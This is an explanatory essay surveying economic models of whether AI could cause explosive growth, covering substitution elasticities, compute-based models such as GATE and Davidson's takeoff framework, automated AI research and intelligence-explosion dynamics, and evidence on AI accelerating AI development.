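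Davidson explains that the crucial condition in many models is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, rises above 1. Some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, could then make up for the loss of any worker, even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers.

Suppose one worker and one machine together produce 1 unit, with equal weights. The table shows output per machine as the number of machines grows and the number of workers stays the same.

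| Machines per worker | Output per machine, σ = 1 | Output per machine, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

An elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1 lets growth continue but does not necessarily make it fast. Output per machine falls towards zero when σ is 1, but never falls below 0.25 when σ is 2. With 25 percent of output invested and 5 percent depreciation, that floor supports growth of only about 1 percent a year.

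A high price for the machines would delay full automation but not prevent it. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all human work at some fixed price, rising wages will eventually make the machine cheaper than a person.

Land and natural resources could slow growth because people cannot make more of them. They now account for less than 5 percent of the value of output. If their share stayed at 5 percent and machines accounted for the other 95, output would eventually grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with one and a half times now. If technology grew 1.3 percent a year, output would then grow 26 percent a year. But in this model, starting from the economy in the first example, growth would take nearly a century to rise from 10 to 20 percent. If machines did the research too, growth would again be hyperbolic, because 0.95 + 0.32 is more than 1.

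### A temporary surge

Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that growth could exceed 30 percent a year while AI made the economy many times larger, even if AI then stopped adding to it. This could happen without full automation or a permanent change in growth.

In one hypothetical economy, production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. AI performs 90 percent of the tasks in unlimited quantities. All the workers move to the remaining 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The abundance of everything else makes that labour ten times as productive, and total output rises a hundredfold. If this happened within about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year. If it took 50 years, the average would be below 10 percent.

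Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments, mainly because AI could not do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities. If AI only increased the resources for each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. That rise would have to take less than nine years to count as explosive growth. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. A surge would therefore depend on how quickly companies could build more chips.

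### Automation driven by data

The models so far assume that machines can do the work, or that AI will learn to do it. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) instead model automation as a result of production. Whenever firms perform a task, they generate data that make machines better at it. Each extra piece of data helps less than the one before, but data never wear out. Firms switch a task from people to machines when machines can do it more cheaply.

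With a fixed amount of capital, this process is slow. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, machines eventually take over almost all tasks, but each halving of the share left to people takes longer than the last. Growth fades in the long run.

The result changes when people can invest in more machines. More machines produce more output and therefore more data, which raise A, and a higher A makes the machines multiply faster. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite by some finite date, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. This also holds when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because machines gradually learn to do them all.

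Trammell and Korinek suggest that the need for data could slow growth, since virtual researchers might have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce the information they need. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, this dependence on data speeds growth up, because automated production supplies the data. Their proof does not show when growth would explode, and it assumes that enough data can make machines productive at any task. If machines could not learn some essential task from any amount of data, people would still have to do it, and the number of people would again limit growth.

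## What do the compute-based models predict?

The models of full automation show how fast an economy of machines could grow, but most do not show when machines will be able to do the work. Compute-based models estimate the timing from the computing power that goes into AI. They also cover the years when AI can do only some tasks and people must do the rest.

### From dollars to automated tasks

In the fullest versions, the economy runs in a loop. Money buys chips, which add to effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output buys more chips.

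The early steps are fairly easy to measure. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each dollar spent on the chip buys roughly 10^18 operations a year. Better software also reduces the computing needed for a given level of performance. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model by the research institute Epoch AI, cites estimates that this requirement halves every 9 to 16 months.

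Developers use computing power to train an AI model and then to run it, which is called inference. Training largely determines which tasks the model can do. Developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but every copy needs chips to run on, so the computing power available for inference determines how many AI workers can do those tasks at once.

The hardest step to measure is the one from effective compute to tasks. GATE uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

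share automated = f + (1 − f) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the effective compute used to train the best AI system, C₀ is the level at which further automation begins, and C₁ is the level at which AI can do all tasks. The share of tasks already automated at C₀ is f. Suppose AI that can do 20 percent of tasks takes 10^32 operations to train, and AI that can do all of them takes 10^36. Each tenfold rise in effective compute then adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks automated. The path of automation depends on C₁ and on the size of the gap between C₀ and C₁, and nobody can observe either in advance.

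### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Davidson built a model of this kind for a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The model extends an earlier forecast by Cotra, in which chips and software improved at steady rates. In Davidson's version, they improve faster as research spending rises and AI takes over some of the research.

Davidson's median estimate is that training AI to do every cognitive task as well as a human professional would take 10^36 operations with 2020 software. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about a trillionth as many by the age of 30. Davidson guesses that training AI to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times fewer operations than training it to do all of them. He counts AI as able to do a task if companies could profitably automate it within a year.

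Davidson's best guess is that going from 20 to 100 percent would take about three years. To cross a 10,000-fold gap in that time, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year. He thinks it would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period and could grow as much as 100-fold. The table shows how long it takes to cross the gap at different growth rates.

| Gap between 20% and 100% automation | Effective compute grows 5-fold a year | 22-fold | 100-fold |
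|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |

Davidson expects rapid growth in effective compute because AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. When he wrote, the world spent only about $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research, so both could expand enormously. Developers could also use a larger share of existing chips for training. AI would also probably automate much of AI research before it automated 20 percent of the wider economy.

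The width of the gap is harder to judge. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees although their brains are only about three times as large, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can bring a large gain in ability. But AI does best where data are plentiful or answers are easy to check, so it might do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest. Davidson noted that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training than other benchmarks would require, and he expected the range to be wider for real work.

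He gives about a 15 percent chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year and a 40 percent chance that it lasts more than five. If full automation required only 10^31 operations, the takeoff would be much faster, because there would be less room for a wide gap. He finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless full automation requires at least 10^38. With the final requirement fixed, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three, because AI starts to help with research later.

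These forecasts describe what AI could do, and companies would take longer to use it. Davidson tentatively expects AI to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 percent, provided that it does what people intend. The model omits some obstacles to developing and deploying AI and some kinds of sudden breakthrough, so he used his judgement to adjust its results.

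A three-year takeoff would not necessarily lead to explosive growth. World output was about $100 trillion when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to workers. If AI only saved the wages of the workers it replaced, raising its share of the work from 20 to 95 percent over ten years would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth. For growth to reach 30 percent a year, AI would have to do far more work than the people it replaced. Whether it could depends on how many AI workers the world's chips can run.

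### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

In GATE's default settings, running an AI worker for a year takes about 10^15 operations on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest. The model assumes that 10^28 operations a year were available at the start of 2025, enough to run about 300 million AI workers on tasks of medium difficulty but only 10,000 on the hardest. By comparison, the world has about 3.6 billion human workers.

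The model has three modules. The compute module turns spending into effective compute, the automation module turns effective compute into automated tasks and AI workers, and the economy module turns their work into output. Labour has a weight of 0.65 in production and consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61.

The model replaces companies and markets with an imaginary planner, who divides world output each year among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner knows how AI will develop and chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, discounting the future by 5 percent a year.

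Chips become expensive when the planner buys them quickly, because new chip factories take about two years to build. At the default settings, expanding the chip stock by a tenth in a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs ten times the normal price.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They were surprised to find such large effects so far from full automation.

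The table, calculated from GATE's production function, helps explain the result. It shows how many times larger output could be if AI did unlimited work on the automated tasks and other capital kept pace, compared with an economy in which people do every task.

| Share of tasks automated | Default (σ = 0.61) | Workers cannot change tasks (σ = 0.61) | Strongest bottlenecks allowed (σ = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
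| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 16 |

A 2.5-fold rise in output equals only five years of 20 percent annual growth, so GATE's high growth rates depend both on how quickly AI spreads through the first 30 percent of tasks and on how well tasks substitute for one another.

The speed comes from investment. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build data centres, was a $500 billion commitment. The planner spends so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and reaching full automation sooner would capture much of that value sooner. But in GATE's cost formula, chip prices rise so steeply with spending that $25 trillion spent entirely on chips would buy only about four times as many as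 $200 billion, roughly what AI companies spent in 2024.

Potlogea and Ho treat the model as a guide to broad patterns. They call its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they tested three changes that might slow growth:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and so do less of it.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
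- Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and still exceeds 30 percent around full automation. The first two cut initial investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why actual investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation or taxes and doubt about the cost of automating physical work. They take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may see faults in the model. If so, the model's growth rates are in doubt as well as its dates, because growth at 30 percent automation depends on how fast the economy reached that level.

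The three changes are also a limited test. In the simulation, automation still reaches 100 percent even when investors fear it will stop at 30 percent. The results show that explosive growth can occur despite these obstacles if AI eventually learns to do everything, an assumption many sceptics reject.

GATE holds total factor productivity (TFP) constant, so AI improves chips and AI software but no other technology, and growth levels off after full automation. Letting AI improve technology in general would speed growth up, often making it hyperbolic, but would also make the planner's problem very hard to solve. Other simplifications make the projected growth faster: the model doesn't treat robots separately, and it includes no shortage of training data and no companies with the power to restrict supply.

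Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to put the chance of growth exceeding 30 percent a year by the end of the century below 1 percent or above 99 percent. Almost every forecast in the debate falls between those limits, including Davidson's estimate of a 30 percent chance.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a simpler model to study how the difficulty of human work affects growth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, the maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, much as computing power has. The share of work that machines can take over each year depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity.

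| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit, so some tasks always remain | About 2% growth a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Growth rises to 18% |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Growth rises to 18%, but sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | A surge, then slower growth |

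The 5- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.5, long-run growth is 0.01 / (1 − 0.5), or 2 percent. Faster automation raises growth until saving becomes the limit, because saving must fund the machines that do the newly automated tasks.

Once machines can do everything, the economy again follows Y = AK, but people now choose how much to invest:

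growth = (A − discount rate − depreciation) / η

η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and more later. Korinek and Suh set A, the yearly output per unit of capital, at 0.5, the discount rate at 4 percent, depreciation at 10 percent and η at 2. Growth is therefore (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2, or 18 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of output invested | Growth after full automation |
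|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh's values | 56% | 18% |
| People care less about steady consumption (η = 1) | 92% | 36% |
| People care more about it (η = 3) | 44% | 12% |
| Capital is as productive as in the US in 2019 (A = 0.29) | 60% | 7.5% |
| People invest a fixed 25% of output | 25% | 2.5% |

The 18 percent figure thus requires people to invest more than half of what they produce. If they invested only a quarter, growth would stay near its present rate.

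Growth can take off before automation is complete. At the start of the simulations, machines do 61 percent of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. With that much capital, workers stop being scarce once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, because there are enough people to do the rest. At that point, wages fall to what it would cost to use a machine instead.

Unless automation continues, workers become scarce again as machines multiply. In the bout-of-automation scenario, this happens after about nine years. Wages then recover, and growth again depends on how fast machines learn the remaining tasks. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek writes that the economy's path depends critically on the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress.

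Two extensions change the long-run result completely. If a fixed resource such as minerals has a weight of 10 percent in production and technology stands still, growth eventually stops. If machines also do research, output can become infinite in finite time. The condition, in the notation used earlier, is

share of research automated / (β × share of production not automated) > 1

If β is 3, Jones's estimate for the whole economy, automating just over 75 percent of both research and production would be enough. But this extension sets σ at 1, so the remaining tasks are a much weaker constraint than in the main model. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them.

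Their main model also leaves out the effect of growth on AI, so machines learn new tasks at the same pace whether the economy booms or stagnates. It assumes that investors can build any amount of capital quickly at no extra cost. The model can show what would follow if full automation arrived in 5 or 20 years, but it provides no evidence for either date.

### Does more computing power mean more automation?

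All three models rank tasks on a single scale, from easy to hard for AI. GATE's technical paper acknowledges that this obscures the difference between software improvements that let AI do the same things with less compute and those that let it do something new. A single measure of effective compute treats both alike, so automation could come earlier or later than the measure suggests.

Data may be another limit, since more chips may not help if developers run out of useful text or cannot collect enough examples of physical work. *GATE* defends its focus on computing with evidence that AI performance improves predictably as training grows, and argues that few other factors forecast progress as well. But that evidence mostly concerns benchmarks, and does not show how many paid tasks a given improvement will automate.

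Very large training runs may also be impractical. Chips have to exchange data while they work, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that the resulting delays could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even a run at the upper limit would need software at least 100,000 times as efficient as in 2020 to match Davidson's 10^36. Using more computing to run the model could make up part of the shortfall. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in that computing improves ability as much as a tenfold larger training run, although the gains eventually run out.

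Some economists object that the list of tasks is not fixed, because new technology has always created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines have all these abilities, they can do the new job too. This is a good answer for full automation, but new combinations of abilities could still take time to automate during the transition.

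Critics also point out that GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy and the robots needed for manual work. Potlogea and Ho answer that some AI researchers find the model too cautious, since it does not allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without a much larger economy. Criticism from both sides is a reason for wide uncertainty, but it does not show that the errors cancel out. In reply to worries about the last few tasks, Davidson argues that AI that could do 90 percent of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract investment, so he thinks the other 10 percent would soon follow.

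### Is computing power growing fast enough?

The supply of chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold, largely because of newer chips.

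The world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At full capacity, those chips could perform about 4.5 × 10^29 operations a year, enough for about 450,000 AI workers on GATE's hardest tasks. The number of AI workers would match the human workforce in about six years if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, or in about nine years if it grew 2.6-fold a year. Better software would shorten both periods.

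Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with the software gains cited in GATE, this implies that effective compute is growing about 8- to 13-fold a year. At that rate, developers would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in about four years, even without the acceleration he expects.

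If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of the stock nearly doubles each year. That cannot continue indefinitely, but the share is still small. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a thousandth of what the January 2026 stock could perform in a year.

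Grok 4's training run also allows a rough check of Davidson's requirement. If software had become 100 times as efficient since 2020, the run would be worth 5 × 10^28 operations in his units, which is 1/2,000 of the 10^32 at which he expects AI to be able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. If AI can do that share of tasks with much less computing, his estimate for full automation may also be too high, and the takeoff could come sooner and go faster. But the gap between 20 percent and full automation could also be wider than he thought, and the remaining tasks would then take longer. Early success at some tasks does not show which is the case.

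Money may become a tighter limit. GATE's planner can draw on the output of the whole world, while companies have to pay for chips from their own income or with outside financing. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors to keep expanding at the same pace.

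## Could automating AI research be enough by itself?

Better software could ease the shortage of money for chips by letting companies get more work from the chips they already own. If AI did the research that improves AI software, each advance would in effect add researchers, and the next advance could come sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called such a process an "intelligence explosion". It might set off explosive economic growth even while people still did most other work.

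In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek work out when this would happen.

### Four sectors that feed one another

The model applies the research equation separately to AI software, computer chips and technology in general. A fourth sector produces goods and services. AI does a share of the tasks in each sector. The amount of work it can do depends on effective compute, which rises with software quality and with the quality and number of chips.

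Suppose effective compute rises by 1 percent. AI can then do more software research and more chip research, and both add to effective compute again. This is the technological feedback loop. AI can also produce more goods and do more general research, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. This is the economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the first 1 percent eventually leads to more than another 1 percent:

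f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does. Y stands for goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware (chip) research and A for general research. Each r measures the returns to research in that field. The last term is divided by 1 − α because better general technology also lets the economy build more machines.

Because the terms add up, several loops that are too weak on their own can together cause an explosion. With the paper's estimates, the condition becomes

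f_Y + 1 f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

Chip research counts most because chips have improved so much for each increase in research. Automating a fifth of it would reach the threshold with no automation anywhere else. Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold, so whether it is enough depends on small contributions from the other sectors. Automating all general research would get only about halfway. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, it would have to do more than 1/7.53 of them, or about 13 percent.

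Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long growth would take to reach a singularity, the date at which the equations give infinite output.

| Tasks done by AI | Left side of the condition | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |

A higher total does not always mean an earlier explosion. The third case has a higher total than the first, but growth explodes soonest in the first, probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy.

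### How much depends on the estimates?

The six-year result requires returns to software research above 0.67, since the 5 percent automation elsewhere contributes 0.33. The paper uses 1, but the evidence is thin. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. For AI software as a whole, it cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, growth would not explode in the first case in the table.

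The 13 percent threshold depends more on chips. The value of 5 for chip research counts laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that researchers alone account for about 3, though better chips also make AI more capable, which raises the figure again. With a value of 3, equal automation would have to reach 18 percent. If chips were close to their physical limits and the value fell to 1, the threshold would be 28 percent, still far short of full automation.

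The simulated dates are less well supported than the condition for an explosion, because the simulation uses investment rates that the paper calls unrealistic, and an alternative calibration in an appendix gives much slower results. Tasks that AI cannot do could slow growth further, although the paper finds that an explosion is still possible if automation advances fast enough.

### How far could software go alone?

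The software loop has attracted the most attention because it is the quickest. A company can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers AI could add. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens while doing research tasks for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

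To see how quickly such a workforce could speed up progress, they average estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. These give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. With a fixed stock of chips and full automation, research input rises in proportion to software quality, A. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to

A^(λ − β) = A^0.39

Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next one takes 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for software, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

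A λ above 1 is unusual, since growth models normally assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The larger uncertainty is whether r exceeds 1. The 90 percent ranges for r in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

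The estimates also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some gains credited to research may have come from larger training runs. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI progress could accelerate before software reached its limits. They give about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The three and ten years are measured at recent rates of progress, which came from both more chips and better software.

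As an illustration, Davidson and Houlden take a millionfold improvement in software, which might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. In a later online discussion, one of them agreed that the limits of software were much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, so very large explosions deserved more weight.

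### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

AI researchers need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. If a company added millions of AI researchers but no chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

The dispute is about how large those experiments must be. Methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. More efficient software would not let a given stock of chips support more full-scale tests, because companies would use the efficiency to train larger models. Chan and colleagues report work by Whitfill and Wu that suggests a software-only explosion is impossible in that case. For example, if researchers and experiments had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited researchers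 could only double the effective research input.

Another option is to learn from small experiments. Developers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this or choose their experiments more carefully. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that such workarounds could sustain the feedback loop. After allowing for the cost of experiments, they consider an r of 0.5 to 2 reasonable, which leaves open whether automating AI research would be enough by itself.

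Data on how well small experiments predict large ones would help settle this question, but AI companies hold most of that data. The answer matters most for a software-only explosion. In the four-sector model, chip research and higher output also add computing power, though new chips take longer to arrive than new software.

Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, and researchers, however capable, cannot use the new model until it is ready. Developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, but nobody knows how much they can improve it.

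### Does fast progress have to become infinite?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that these delays change the mathematics. In the research equation, improvement is continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, progress comes in rounds, as researchers use one system to build another. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that output or capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

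Suppose each round of research doubles an AI system's capability. The first round takes a year, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. If no round can take less than three months, only four fit, and capability rises 16-fold in those two years. After that, it grows 16-fold a year.

Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Making each round more productive does not remove the limit, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Ord therefore expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. It also shows that when discoveries arrive at random, the date of a singularity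 is uncertain even if every parameter is known. As the date approaches, this uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left.

These results are a good reason not to take the six-year date literally, but they are a weaker objection to explosive growth, which requires only 30 percent a year. In the example above, the final rate is 1,500 percent a year without any singularity. AI progress would therefore stay modest only if the minimum generation time were long or each round's gain were small.

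### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

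METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain and would not rule out an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

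Outsiders cannot verify the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could show other companies how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

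The evidence from public models is less clear. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump in ability rather than a lasting acceleration, and that the case for a lasting acceleration rests on models Anthropic has not released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method can speed up progress for a time without AI speeding up AI research.

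Employees' estimates are much higher than the measured gain. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's rate of progress only doubled. METR gives these informal polls little weight. In its May 2026 survey, AI users reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Someone who finishes a task sooner may still have to wait for colleagues or experiments, and may spend the time saved on less valuable tasks.

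OpenAI tracks how much its research staff use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked, while staff ran more experiments and handed the agents more complex tasks. Li and colleagues point out that these figures measure activity rather than useful research. OpenAI noted that growth in computing power makes the figures harder to interpret, and that people still had to steer the work. Its GPT-6 model also fails some debugging tasks from the company's research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

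Google reports that it uses AI in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, though how much varies by task. Wide use does not by itself mean faster progress. Chan and colleagues, who cite Google's account, add that models that do well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive at real work.

### How close is the threshold?

A doubling in speed does not show that the feedback can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the process to an epidemic, whose growth depends on how many new infections each case causes. The effects of an improvement in AI compound if it leads to a larger improvement in the next generation, and fade if it leads to a smaller one. Either can happen whether progress looks fast or slow.

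Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or training compute. Progress could still fall short of this if new ideas became harder to find too quickly. In a METR note from July 2026, two of the researchers said that limits on data, chips or experiments might end an acceleration early, but that they could not rule out a long and rapid one. They were least sure how strongly gains in model capability speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

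Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If that were the automated share of software research in the Davidson model, it would contribute 0.26 towards the required total of 1. To make up the rest, AI would also have to do about 15 percent of chip research, or a smaller share combined with other work. The share of work completed only roughly approximates the share of tasks automated, but a rise of 25 percentage points in five months suggests that the software term could change quickly.

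### From better AI to higher GDP

All this laboratory evidence is about AI progress rather than economic growth. If AI did all software research but no other work, it could improve enormously while GDP rose only through the AI industry's own sales and investment. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues therefore make the boost to the economy depend on companies in every sector using AI.

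The standard production function shows how much the breadth of AI use matters. The next table assumes that AI does a fixed share of the labour tasks, σ is 1, and people invest part of the extra output in more machines. It shows how fast effective compute would have to grow for AI alone to raise output by 30 percent a year.

| Share of labour tasks done by AI | Required yearly growth in effective compute |
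|---|---|
| 5% | 190-fold |
| 10% | 14-fold |
| 20% | 3.7-fold |
| 50% | 1.7-fold |

At a 5 percent share, even a tenfold rise in effective compute would raise output by only about 12 percent once investment had adjusted. At a 50 percent share, the required growth in effective compute would be less than a doubling each year. The table's estimates are optimistic, because with a σ below 1 the required growth would be higher, and at the smaller shares even unlimited compute might not be enough.

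Faster AI research could raise the share itself by teaching AI to do new kinds of work. That is the most plausible way for a software explosion to become an economic one, but progress may be uneven. In mathematics and coding, AI can try an answer, check it at once and learn from the result. Ord points out that even unlimited computing might not produce good results where there is no clear test of success. Chan and colleagues note that AI may have to wait for slow and costly experiments in biology. They add that even AI far better than people at most intellectual work might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, since companies would still have to build supply chains for new materials and comply with regulations. Automated research has a much smaller effect on growth in Anthropic's economic model than in the Davidson model.

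## Could a few tasks that machines cannot do hold growth down?

If AI made most things cheap, people would spend more of their income on the rest. William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago, so concerts have become expensive relative to factory goods. Understanding AI gives clothing as another example. Nineteenth-century families bought more clothes as prices fell. By the mid-twentieth century most Americans had full closets, and further price cuts mainly freed money for health care, education and recreation, which need many workers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks such bottlenecks largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

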